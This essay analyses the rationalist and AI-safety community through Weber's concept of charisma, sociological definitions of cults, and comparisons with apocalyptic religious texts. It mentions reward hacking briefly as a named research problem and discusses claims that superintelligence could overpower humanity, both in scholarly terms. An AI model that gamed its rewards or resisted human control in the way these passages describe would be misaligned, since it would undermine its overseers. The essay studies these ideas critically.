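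Davis doubted that Yudkowsky was much more charismatic than Kurzweil. He thought the difference was that rationalist philosophy seemed credible to people in Silicon Valley who already spoke the language of science and technology. Educated laymen's first reaction to talk of the Singularity was to compare it to religion. Davis suspected that Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences and built a subculture partly because he had to get people past that reaction.

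The argument counts against a simple version of the religious reading, since Kurzweil should have had the larger movement if promises of immortality were enough to create one. It is weaker evidence that the ideas mattered more than Yudkowsky himself, because he and Kurzweil differ in other ways. Yudkowsky had a forum where readers could answer him, while Kurzweil mostly wrote books. Kurzweil also expects the Singularity to follow from existing trends whatever his readers do, whereas Yudkowsky gives his readers what Weber called a mission by telling them that somebody has to solve alignment first.

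Davis also seems to use "charisma" to mean personal appeal, which is not what Weber meant. An essay that TaxProf Blog reposted goes further and criticises Weber for treating charisma as something leaders have. Its author, who studied American movements from Puritan mystics to management gurus, found that surprisingly few of the leaders had good looks, charm or oratorical skill. Instead, they told followers a story about the meaning of their lives. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether people followed the man or the message. But this definition is so broad that it would also cover many climate scientists and trade union organisers. Weber's version is more useful here because the evidence can count against it.

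The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom is a better comparison than Kurzweil. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as Yudkowsky and persuaded many people, though Bostrom had no forum or subculture of his own. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work, but it suggests that the argument can spread without Yudkowsky's personal authority. It does not explain why a community with group houses and its own vocabulary formed around Yudkowsky and not Bostrom.

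In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025), the philosophers Agar and Vilaça extend Weber's concept of charisma from people to events. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the Terminator films. They argue that people can only worry so much, and that a threat as gripping as Skynet may take up too much of that worry and leave too little for climate change. A threat's charisma may help to explain public attention to AI, but it can't explain why people join the rationalist community, since huge audiences have watched the Terminator films without joining a movement.

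Other scholars have written about AI and prophecy without studying authority in the rationalist community. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) compares what technology executives, scientists and journalists have said about AI with Hebrew Bible prophecy. Its evidence is posts, books, interviews and news reports, which can show that someone talks like a prophet but not that anyone obeys. No scholar appears to have carried out a full Weberian study of the community. Researchers would have to ask members, among other things, whether they had ever followed advice from Yudkowsky that they thought was wrong.

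### Routinisation or an ordinary research field

*Routinization*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, explains that charismatic authority depends on a personal relationship with the leader, so it cannot directly survive the leader's loss. If the group is to continue, its authority has to be based on tradition or on rules and offices instead. Weber thought followers' own interests encourage this change. Most eventually want a secure living and a family life, so they set up paid posts, regular funding and entry requirements.

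Much of this has happened around AI risk. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into five research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This produced trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. AI companies now publish safety frameworks for handling catastrophic risks. The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who has studied the rationalists and effective altruists, told The New York Times that they had built "a vast, well-funded ecosystem to spread, amplify and validate their ideology".

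Every successful research field, however, acquires grants, jobs and training programmes. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives a less dramatic history. It dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to adopt AI systems, and traces some of its roots to safety engineering and technology ethics. It also describes the field as broadening its scope in response to critics. The growth of institutions therefore cannot settle the matter, though several other things could.

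When charisma becomes routine, office holders get their legitimacy from the founder, as a bishop does through the laying on of hands. In a research field, people earn standing through their work, and a newcomer can rise while saying that the founder is wrong. Ngo and Christiano both became prominent in AI safety while disagreeing with Yudkowsky about how AI will develop, which favours reading AI safety as an ordinary research field.

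A second question is how much the founder's verdict counts. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky wrote that the field was not making real progress and that a billion dollars would buy "mostly noise". Weber expected conflict between a leader's personal charisma and the offices that grow up around it, so the quarrel alone doesn't show whether Yudkowsky's authority was charismatic. But donors kept giving and researchers kept publishing, and it is hard to find signs that his judgment harmed them much.

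The field does worse on openness to outside checks. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes it as insular and says it developed mainly outside universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues noted in an ethnographic study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes a code that would make researchers share their materials publicly and let others verify their claims. These are real weaknesses, but they are those of a close network in which many people vouch for one another, whereas charismatic authority would require that trust to trace back to one person.

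The company safety frameworks are the clearest case. *Whose Safety?* objects that companies design them internally, without democratic deliberation, which is a complaint about corporate power. In Weber's terms, the authority behind the frameworks is legal. Some of their ideas may well derive from Yudkowsky's, but companies enforce them as employers, and an engineer would have to follow them even without having heard of him.

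Routinisation is a more plausible description of MIRI, which exists largely because of Yudkowsky's ideas. MIRI has changed executive directors as other nonprofits do, but a board cannot appoint someone to his role as its leading thinker, and by his own account he tried to find a successor and failed. Weber listed several ways in which groups replace a charismatic leader, including searching for someone who shows the same signs and letting the founder choose. Weber's theory will have described MIRI and its supporters well if, after Yudkowsky stops working, they look for another person with his gift or settle arguments by quoting him. If they behave like an ordinary research field, they will gradually stop citing him.

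## What sociologists of religion mean by a cult

Weber's theory explains how one person gains authority over others, whereas calling the rationalists a cult is a claim about a whole group. Sociologists of religion have tried for decades to define "cult" or replace the term. Their definitions apply differently to someone who reads LessWrong, someone who lives among rationalists in Berkeley, and a member of a small group that shares a house.

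### Why most scholars avoid the word

Sociologists once used "cult" as a neutral technical term. Bainbridge and Stark (1985), in *Scientology*, distinguished cults from sects by their origin. A sect breaks away from an existing religion and claims to restore the true faith, as Luther did, while a cult introduces something new to its society, either invented or imported from abroad. The University of Virginia's *Cult Group Controversies* quotes Bainbridge and Stark's shorter definition of a cult as "a deviant religious organization with novel beliefs and practices". "Deviant" here means only that the group departs from its society's norms.

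In everyday speech, "cult" means something much worse than it does in sociology. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, lists what people take the word to imply, including financial rackets, child abuse, irresistible brainwashing and possibly mass suicide. She objects that this makes part of the definition what research should find out. To find out whether a group abuses its members, a researcher has to identify the group without assuming that it does.

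The word "cult" also affects people's opinions of groups they know nothing about. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, in Guyana. Two months later, residents of Washington, DC, answered survey questions about several religious movements, one of which did not exist. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter disapproved of it, as Barker (1986) recounts in *Religious Movements*.

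Since the 1970s most scholars have preferred "new religious movement" to "cult", as a neutral term for a recent religious group outside the established traditions. Barker's test is whether most members are converts rather than people born into the group. She expects such a group to be enthusiastic, to attract an atypical part of the population and to meet suspicion from outsiders. Many of the movements of the 1970s appealed mainly to young, well-educated, white middle-class people. Much of this description fits the rationalists, but it would also fit a new political movement.

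Whether the rationalists are religious depends on the definition. For Bainbridge and Stark, a religion must rest on supernatural assumptions. They use "compensator" for a promise of great reward that nobody can check yet, and point out that many compensators are not religious. One of their nonreligious examples is cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future science will revive them. Barker uses a broader definition from the theologian Paul Tillich, for whom faith is whatever answers questions of ultimate concern, such as the purpose of life. This definition covers the Raelians, who call their movement an atheistic religion, and might cover some rationalists.

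A writer on LessWrong who thinks rationalism is very close to a religion has argued that the supernatural part hardly matters. The writer says that someone who hopes a friendly AI will let them live forever must have much the same thoughts and feelings as a Christian who hopes for heaven. A commenter asked in reply what anyone would do differently depending on whether rationalism "is a religion". The writer is probably right about the feelings, but whether a belief is supernatural matters for judging it. Observation can count against a claim about what machines will do, whereas Bainbridge and Stark hold that religion as such cannot be disproved in that way.

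### Audience cults, client cults and cult movements

Bainbridge and Stark sort cults by how organised they are:

- An audience cult has almost no organisation. People take in its ideas through books, magazines, broadcasts or the occasional lecture, as many UFO enthusiasts do.
- A client cult sells or provides a service, such as a therapy. The providers may be well organised, but their clients are not, and many of those clients keep another religion.
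- A cult movement is a full religious organisation that people join.

These categories describe how organised a group is, not how harmful it is. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *New Religious Movements* explains that cult movements try to meet all of their members' spiritual needs but differ widely in how much time and energy they take. A group that asks for most of its members' time, loyalty and private life, and makes leaving hard, is better called a high-demand group. Only some cult movements are high-demand groups, and a business or a political party can be one too.

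Scientology began as a client cult and grew into a cult movement. L. Ron Hubbard promised its customers a state called "clear", in which they would have perfect recall and never catch colds. In 1950 he presented a supposedly clear physics student to an audience in Los Angeles, and she could not remember the colour of his tie. Bainbridge and Stark argue that "clear" later became a rank. Only senior ministers could award it, trainees were not to discuss the course with outsiders, and there were always higher ranks to buy. In 1970 Bainbridge, who was studying the Boston branch as a trainee, quietly asked whether a critical book about Scientology might be accurate. The staff immediately separated him from the other students and gave him therapy for his doubts.

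### What Wallis added

The British sociologist Roy Wallis, who studied Scientology, produced two classifications. The earlier one sorts groups by whether they think they alone have the truth and whether the surrounding society finds them respectable, as Bruce explains in *Wallis, Roy*. Churches and sects both claim sole legitimacy, but only churches are respectable. A denomination is respectable and accepts that other groups may be legitimate. A cult accepts this too, but society regards it as deviant.

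A cult in Wallis's sense is fairly tolerant, and people who call the rationalists a cult usually mean something closer to what he called a sect. The rationalists accept that outsiders can be right about reasoning in general, since they did not invent probability theory and do not claim exclusive knowledge of it. But in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky came much closer to claiming sole access to the truth about AI.

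Wallis's later and better-known classification, from 1984, sorts groups by their attitude to the world. Dawson reprints part of it in *The Nature of New Religious Movements*. World-rejecting movements, such as the Unification Church (the "Moonies") and the Hare Krishnas, think that society has gone badly wrong. Members typically live together, hand over their belongings, work full-time for the group and break with their earlier lives. World-affirming movements accept most of society's goals and offer techniques for reaching them. One of these, est, gave a 60-hour training course and did not ask anyone to believe in it beforehand. World-accommodating movements have few objections to the world and keep their religious practice separate from it.

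Barker called these categories probably the most useful available in 1986, but too crude for detailed comparison. The rationalists are an example of the difficulty, because their workshops on thinking better sound world-affirming, but Wallis found that world-affirming movements were often hostile to intellectual analysis. Werner Erhard, the founder of est, called understanding "the booby prize". These movements also located the source of people's troubles within the individual, whereas people who fear AI locate it in what a few companies are building.

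The rationalists' expectation of imminent catastrophe more closely resembles world rejection. Wallis noticed that groups expecting the end soon don't have time to convert people individually, so they court politicians and other powerful people. MIRI's turn towards policymakers in 2023 follows similar reasoning, but so does any campaign with a deadline. Wallis's world-rejecting movements also condemned industrial society and wanted a simpler, more rural life. Those views are hard to find among rationalists, who mostly like technology and often work in it.

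### Lifton's checklist and the dispute over coercion

Another tradition starts from what groups do to their members. In 1961 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published a study of people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of political re-education. He described eight features of an environment that tries to take over a person's mind. In such an environment:

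1. The group controls what members read and whom they talk to.
2. Leaders stage experiences that seem to happen spontaneously.
3. Members must strive for an impossible purity.
4. Members must confess their failings.
5. The doctrine is sacred and supposedly scientific, so nobody may question it.
6. Stock phrases cut off thought.
7. When the doctrine conflicts with a member's own experience, the doctrine wins.
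8. The group decides who deserves to exist.

Because Lifton was studying a political programme, his features apply to a secular group without any argument over whether it counts as a religion. They also concern conduct, which is what worried relatives want to know about. Alice Mottola, a student of such groups, says in Clearer Thinking's *Cults and Social Needs* (2021) that people who ask her whether a group is a cult usually mean to ask whether it is harmful. (She does not think the label fits the rationality community.)

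Scholars disagree about whether new religions hold their members by coercion. Many psychologists and psychiatrists followed Lifton in thinking that recruits were victims of mind control. Anti-cult groups used this idea to justify "deprogramming", which meant kidnapping members and holding them until they renounced their faith. Most sociologists rejected the mind-control theory. Barker found that 90% of the people who attended a Unification Church workshop did not join, and most who joined left within two years.

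She also pointed out that supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed, whose accounts were much more hostile than those of people who had left of their own accord. But the sociologists had a problem too, because the Unification Church and several other movements sponsored academic conferences, and scholars argued over whether to attend. Barker defended going. Some clinical psychologists also disputed the tests that had found members to be no more disturbed than anyone else.

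Barker's figures are strong evidence against an irresistible technique, but weaker evidence about the few who stayed, some of whom may have been under heavy pressure. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports that social scientists have largely rejected coercion as an adequate explanation of why people join. Even without controlling anyone's mind, a group can make leaving very hard if its members depend on it for housing, work and friends.

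Checklists have a different weakness, in that nobody has agreed how many traits a group must show. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Mottola, suggested that people have between five and ten traits in mind and start calling a group "culty" when it shows three or four. With a list of ten traits, two groups could each show four and have none in common.

A rationalist replied to Metz's 2025 article on LessWrong by checking the community against ten warning signs from the first list that Google returned. Only one applied, the feeling of never being good enough. A commenter then went through the same list as a loyal Mormon would and decided that Mormonism met perhaps one or two of the signs. The list therefore could not distinguish the rationalists from an established church, and a determined critic could probably have scored both much higher. The writer also answered for the whole community,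 but "Where's the authority?", a good question about a forum, may have a different answer in a shared house.

### Readers, a social scene and a shared house

The table applies the four tests to three kinds of rationalist group. It uses Bainbridge and Stark's types by analogy, because none of these groups needs to believe in anything supernatural.

| Test | Readers of LessWrong | The Berkeley social scene | A small live-in group |
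|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Close to an audience cult | A loose network, with some client services | Can become a cult movement |
| Attitude to the world | Mostly world-affirming | Mixed | Can become world-rejecting |
| Claim to the truth | Others can find it too, though many readers are surer of themselves on AI | Much the same | May claim sole access |
| Control over members | Almost none | No central control, but leaving can be costly | Can be extensive |

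Most readers of LessWrong use it like any other website. They can comment, which makes them less passive than the audience for a UFO magazine, and some attend one of the 226 local groups the site has listed. But they can stop reading whenever they like without anyone pursuing them.

The Berkeley scene involves much more of a person's life. The blogger Scott Alexander scored communities on how far they had built a world of their own inside modern society. He gave the Amish 10 out of 10, cults and communes 9.5, and the rationalists 5, the same as the LGBTQ community. He lives on a street with five other rationalist families, and the wider Bay Area community has its own parties, dating sites, holidays and choir. Like most adult education, CFAR's workshops resemble a client cult in form, with a provider and paying clients.

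Someone in that scene may rent a room from one rationalist, work for another and date a third. If they fell out with the group, they could lose their home, job and relationship at once, even if nobody planned it. Much the same can happen in a small university town. The scene has no single leader who can give people orders, but it also has no membership list, so nobody can formally expel a dangerous person or group. One LessWrong commenter remarked that people do not usually live at Lighthaven, and that the community would be more cult-like if they all did.

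The most extreme forms of control become possible in live-in groups, because only there can a leader easily control members' money, sleep and contact with outsiders. But living together does not by itself make a group a cult. Benton House, for example, seems to have helped its residents towards ordinary careers. Classifying a particular house requires knowing who holds the lease and the money, whether residents still see their families, and what happens to someone who says the leader is wrong.

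People who call the community a cult usually don't specify which of these groups they mean. Barker warns against the similar mistake of taking facts about a movement, its leader or its ordinary members and applying them to one of the others. Critics of the rationalists tend to take their evidence from the small groups and apply it to everyone who reads the LessWrong forum. Defenders often cite the open arguments there as if they showed what life is like in every house.

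The small groups in question had leaders of their own, which weakens the case for treating them and the wider rationalist community as one movement. A critic could reply that many new religions have a small, committed core and a much larger band of looser followers, and that scholars still treat each as one movement. That is a fair point about the Unification Church, where both looked to the same leader.

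A better version of the charge, made by a commenter on LessWrong, is that the community produces cults but is not one itself. Testing this would require comparing the rationalists with similar communities, which nobody appears to have done. Barker complained in 1986 that researchers on new religions seldom used control groups.

The available numbers are hard to compare. The Encyclopedia cites a 1995 count of more than 1,500 religious groups in the United States, about half of them unconventional, or roughly one unconventional group for every 350,000 people. Brennan's half a dozen or so groups formed around a community whose active core numbers only in the thousands. That looks like a far higher rate, but a national count will miss most groups of five or ten people, and Brennan was looking for them.

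### Whether writing about cults protects against them

Rationalists have worried about this from the start. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with a cause will drift towards cultishness unless it keeps working against the drift, and that good causes need as much of this work as bad ones. In *Cultish Countercultishness*, written the same month, he denied that cults and other groups are separate natural kinds, which is close to the sociologists' view that groups differ by degree. He thought people who nervously seek assurance that a group is not a cult should look for its particular faults instead.

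Some members think such self-examination protects the community. They point out that rationalists criticise one another constantly and that effective altruists have paid prizes to their critics. The evidence from LessWrong is fairly good. Readers there voted up a newcomer's comment that parts of the Berkeley scene had struck them as cult-like. Another commenter warned that this proves less than it seems to, because a moderately controlling church may also teach its missionaries to listen politely to doubts. Still, the newcomer's reception was very different from what happened to Bainbridge when he asked about a critical book.

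The small groups are a harder test of whether Yudkowsky's warnings worked. Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, which have all faced accusations of abuse or violence, formed years after he published the warnings and drew members from the community. The warnings clearly did not prevent every such group. They may have prevented others, but nobody can count groups that never formed.

Warnings alone are also unlikely to do much in practice. An essay can help someone recognise a bad group, but a person who depends on that group for a room and an income may recognise the signs and still stay. A leader who has read the same essays can use them to point out how the group differs from a cult. Friends, work and housing outside the group would probably protect its members more, because they make it possible to leave.

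## Comparing AI-risk writing with apocalyptic texts

Sociologists who define cults look at how a group is organised and how it treats its members. Other scholars have compared writing about AI with ancient texts about the end of the world. Anyone can check these comparisons against the texts, but it is harder to say what a resemblance proves.

### Geraci's comparison

The comparison builds on work by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

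His ancient sources include 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, two Jewish works written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, and the Christian Book of Revelation. In these texts, good people suffer under evil powers, but God will soon defeat those powers and set up a kingdom without evil. People who enter it will need new bodies like those of angels, because sin has tainted their human ones. God has planned all this, and nobody can prevent it.

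Geraci found the same pattern in popular books that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published between 1988 and 2005. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They look forward to a virtual world where human minds, copied ("uploaded") into machines, live for ever. They also expect future computers to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Evolution and the growth of computing power take the place of God's plan. Geraci called this kind of writing Apocalyptic AI, and developed the comparison in a book of that name (2010) and an article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

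The parallel is close, and Kurzweil makes it easy to draw by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing about the need for a new religion. But critics who apply Geraci's work to the rationalists tend to forget two things about it.

One is that his main texts are by Moravec and Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky is not among the four other authors he names as supporting them. Moravec and Kurzweil also present superhuman machines as good news. Moravec thought the market would keep the machines friendly because "antisocial software would sell poorly", and Yudkowsky later took nearly the opposite view.

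Geraci also sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. He thinks the promises are important because they shape public debate, "whether or not they are plausible". Much of his 2010 article is therefore about their influence. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30% had read at least one of these books, though they may not have believed what they read. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims before.

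Geraci also describes a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Nearly all the contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. That estimate already looks far too cautious, so Geraci was wise to separate the religious pattern from the question of who was right.

### Three texts from before and after the change of mind

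Yudkowsky has written both as an enthusiast for superhuman AI and as an opponent of it. His work therefore shows what happens to the apocalyptic features Geraci identifies when an author stops expecting a good outcome.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out what people working to bring about the Singularity believed. In 2008, during his debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky posted *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his views. The latest text is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

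Alienation is strongest in the 2000 essay. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors "live lives of quiet desperation". Moravec and Kurzweil mainly complain about the limits of the body, but Yudkowsky's list of the world's evils also included child abuse, poverty and tyranny. In the 2008 post he still treated ageing and death as evils. The 2025 book counts on readers to feel nearly the opposite and want the present world to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about that world is that a few companies are racing to build something lethal.

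Yudkowsky described the heavenly new world in full in 2000, under the heading "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. He hoped for "endless growth for every human being", though he admitted that superintelligent machines might have no reason to be fond of people and might break people up for spare atoms. By 2008 he imagined a more modest heaven, in which a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature, and vanish once nobody needed it. He added that this was only his own idea and that he had no business programming it into a machine. In the 2025 book, the way out is a ban on advanced AI, which would let people go on with ordinary life if it worked.

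Purified bodies are also no longer part of the argument. The 2000 essay lists uploading among several possible outcomes and cheerfully mentions "upgrading everyone else to godhood". Yudkowsky still hopes for something similar, but the strength of the case for a ban doesn't depend on whether minds can be uploaded.

Even as an enthusiast, Yudkowsky differed from Kurzweil on inevitability. He thought someone would eventually create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and that "We cannot avoid the issue", but he did not think a good outcome was certain. He asked anyone who saw the Singularity as humanity's moral destiny, or as Armageddon, to keep quiet about it. To him it was a "natural, non-mystical" event that people would bring about by pressing buttons.

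Yudkowsky also argued against delay, writing that it would condemn people now living to die of old age and that he wanted his four grandparents to be there for the Apotheosis. He thought that banning a dangerous technology would only hand it to rogue states and terrorists. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares now call a long global ban "the only real path forward". They are about as sure that superintelligence built with present methods would bring disaster as Kurzweil is of paradise. But they think people can still choose not to build it, whereas no one in Revelation can prevent the end.

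Geraci's scheme does not account for one passage in the 2000 essay. Yudkowsky considered a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which superintelligence was certain to exterminate everyone, including him. He thought humanity might still choose it, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Two years earlier, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he had written that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

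Yudkowsky the enthusiast did not promise his readers the salvation that early Christian readers of Revelation expected, and in that respect he asked for more devotion than was asked of those Christians. The passage also helps to explain his later admission that he had once treated the Singularity as something that could not go wrong. In 1998 he was sure that superintelligent machines would be ethical, which implied that if they killed everyone, it would be the right thing to do. After he gave up that assumption, he saw extinction simply as a disaster.

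The 2025 book also lacks a last judgement, which in the ancient texts separates the righteous from the wicked. Soares said in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that people would die as a side effect of what a machine was doing. Nobody would have deserved it, and those who had seen it coming would die with the rest. In 2000, Yudkowsky had already rejected special treatment for believers. Under his "Principle of Globalism", someone who wanted a Singularity only for themselves did not count as a Singularitarian.

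Of Geraci's features, then, very little survives the loss of guaranteed salvation. What remains is an event of enormous scale that may come soon.

### Cohn's five marks and Wojcik's avertive apocalypticism

Geraci's features come from ancient texts. The historian Norman Cohn studied medieval and later European movements in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). Scholars call such movements millenarian, meaning that their members expect an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. Cohn identified five marks of the salvation they hoped for:

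| Mark | What Cohn meant | The 2000 essay | The 2025 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | The faithful enjoy it as a group | Yes, but for everyone | Everyone dies, or nobody does |
| Terrestrial | It happens on earth, not in a heaven elsewhere | Mostly, in the physical universe | The disaster happens here |
| Imminent | It comes soon and suddenly | Yes | Probably soon, with no date |
| Total | It brings perfection, not mere improvement | Yes, if all goes well | Only the destruction is total |
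| Miraculous | Supernatural powers help to bring it about | No, technology does | No |

The 2000 essay has most of the marks. The 2025 book seems to have several too, but only because the table applies them to destruction, whereas Cohn applied them to salvation. Applied to destruction, the marks "collective", "terrestrial" and "total" would also fit an asteroid strike.

Some critics would dispute the last row, because they think superintelligence functions as a miracle in these arguments. Thelot calls it a "quasi-magical entity". But Yudkowsky and Soares do not appeal to anything outside physics. Whether a machine could do what they fear is a question about premise 4, that a sufficiently capable system could prevail over human resistance. Readers have to settle it by examining the mechanisms.

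The folklorist Daniel Wojcik describes a category that fits AI-risk writing better. He distinguishes belief in a fated end from "avertive apocalypticism", the belief that people can prevent a coming catastrophe if they act in time. Some Catholic visionaries, for instance, have reported warnings from the Virgin Mary that God will punish the world unless people pray and repent.

Most of Yudkowsky's writing since his change of mind has this conditional form. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave their institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, which would make no sense if the catastrophe were fated. When he spoke to Horgan, Yudkowsky saw little prospect of delaying AI by law, but a ban is now his main proposal. His confidence has also varied. In 2022 he proposed, half in jest, that people should think about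 how to "die with dignity", which is much closer to belief in a fated end. By contrast, reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, thought the final chapter of the 2025 book too optimistic about the chances of delay.

Wojcik's category fits partly because it is so broad. People who campaigned against nuclear weapons or for the protection of the ozone layer also thought that disaster was coming and that action could prevent it. Comparing the means of prevention is more informative, and here the 2025 proposals look much more like arms control than like the Marian warnings. Anyone can ask how inspecting data centres would stop someone from training a dangerous system, and can point to ways of cheating, but there is no similar way to check how many prayers it takes to hold back God's anger.

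### Later uses of the comparison

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist (someone who wants to overcome human limits through technology), used the comparison to warn about bias. In a 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume to which Yudkowsky also contributed, he wrote that few people who consider the far future are immune to millennial habits of mind. They may lean towards hope or dread, and towards fatalism or the belief that a few people will save everyone.

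By these measures, Kurzweil is a hopeful fatalist. Yudkowsky moved from hope to dread but still strongly believed that a few people's work could decide the outcome. The measures describe his change better than Geraci's list does, and forecasters can also use them to check their own estimates for each kind of bias.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres proposed a much larger genealogy, covering the movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Extropianism was a 1990s movement for radical technologies, cosmists look forward to people merging with machines, and longtermists treat the far future as a key moral priority.) As *Whose Safety?* summarises their 2024 article, Gebru and Torres trace this "bundle" to the eugenics movement and argue that, like Christianity, it pairs a utopia with an apocalypse, because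 any technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity. They argue that this threat drives members to build the technology first rather than stop.

This last point fills a gap in Geraci's scheme, which doesn't explain why people who fear AI would found AI companies. But the acronym has drawn strong objections. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands in the history of AI. Brennan objects to being put in the same movement as Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI-safety advocates think AI could kill everyone or make them immortal.

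Torres replies that these are family disputes among people who agree on almost everything else. The two sides do share intellectual ancestors and hopes, and Brennan concedes that many of their views are similar. But Torres also places effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, in the bundle. Since the bundle includes both them and people who want a global ban, knowing that someone belongs to it is very little help in predicting what they will do.

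Torres's Truthdig essay *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* applies this reading to the 2025 book and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their utopia. It quotes a 2024 report in which MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". It also quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create "godlike things" that care about each other, though he added that people do not face this choice. Torres concludes that the two men do not mind if *Homo sapiens* dies out, if better beings replace it. Brennan disputes this, describing Yudkowsky as "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

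The quotations are good evidence that Yudkowsky still hopes for a transhuman future. They are weaker evidence of concealment, since he said these things in public and MIRI published its report. Torres rejects that future entirely, but agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably annihilate everyone, and wants a permanent ban. So people can accept the warning without wanting the utopia, and the fear of extinction cannot simply be the counterpart of a hope for heaven.

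Syed Mustafa Ali also criticised Geraci in 2019, arguing that a study of religion alone misses how religion and race have worked together since the colonial period. In his view, talk of existential risk from AI is part of a "White Crisis" and helps, perhaps only rhetorically, to maintain white dominance when others contest it.

*Whose Safety?* gives some figures relevant to whose harms get attention. It used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only eight of the 2,182 papers on AI safety mentioned race. That count is low partly because each paper could go into only one class and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination. The figures also cannot show that apocalyptic belief caused the neglect, since a researcher who studies reward hacking may ignore race for the same reason that most engineers do.

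Thelot's essay is the most direct attempt to fit fear of AI into an old plot. She lists six stages of a millenarian story:

1. The world is in a fallen state.
2. A prophet warns of what is coming.
3. A period of suffering begins.
4. Humanity's survival hangs in the balance.
5. A higher power intervenes.
6. A perfect age follows.

In her version of the AI story, human bodies are the fallen state, and the prophecy is that AI will free people from them. Mass unemployment is the suffering, misaligned superintelligence is the threat to survival, and the technologist who solves alignment is the saviour.

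Thelot finds all six stages only by combining different people's views. The first two stages and the last come mainly from the optimists, and the threat to survival comes from the people she calls doomers. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book doesn't promise liberation from the body, and it has no heroic technologist, since they want the technologists to stop. Thelot infers that the warnings are of less concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but a shared plot could not establish that.

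Her argument is stronger when she asks who would get into the promised future. Someone has to own the machines, and she thinks salvation by uploading would go to those who could afford it. This is a fair challenge to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, when he wanted godhood for everyone but gave few reasons to expect that everyone would get it. It has less force against the later warnings, because people would not have to pay for a place in a world that simply continued.

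### Where a likeness can come from

Two texts can resemble each other because one borrows from the other's tradition, because both use a common form of story, or because both describe the same kind of event.

Geraci favours the view that AI writing borrowed these ideas from religion. He describes belief in uploading and superhuman machines as "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His best evidence is a contrast with Japan. Shinto priests performed rites there when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. If people with a different religious background tell different stories about robots, religion probably has some influence on those stories. But Japan is only one country, and Geraci himself says that such research needs much more data. He also concedes that nobody could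 have predicted uploading from a study of ancient Christianity, so the connection is visible only in hindsight, when it is easy to find.

Yudkowsky may have borrowed from religious apocalyptic writing, directly or indirectly. He has written about growing up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and he took the Singularity from Vinge's science fiction, which may have carried older religious themes with it. Neither fact establishes which ideas he took from which source. On his website, Yudkowsky now tells readers to forget the word "Singularity" because of its "unsavory connotations", and says that the kind he works on has little to do with the steady growth of computing power. He has therefore dropped an important part of the apocalyptic pattern as well as the name, because the growth of computing power plays the same role in Kurzweil's writing as God's plan did in the ancient texts.

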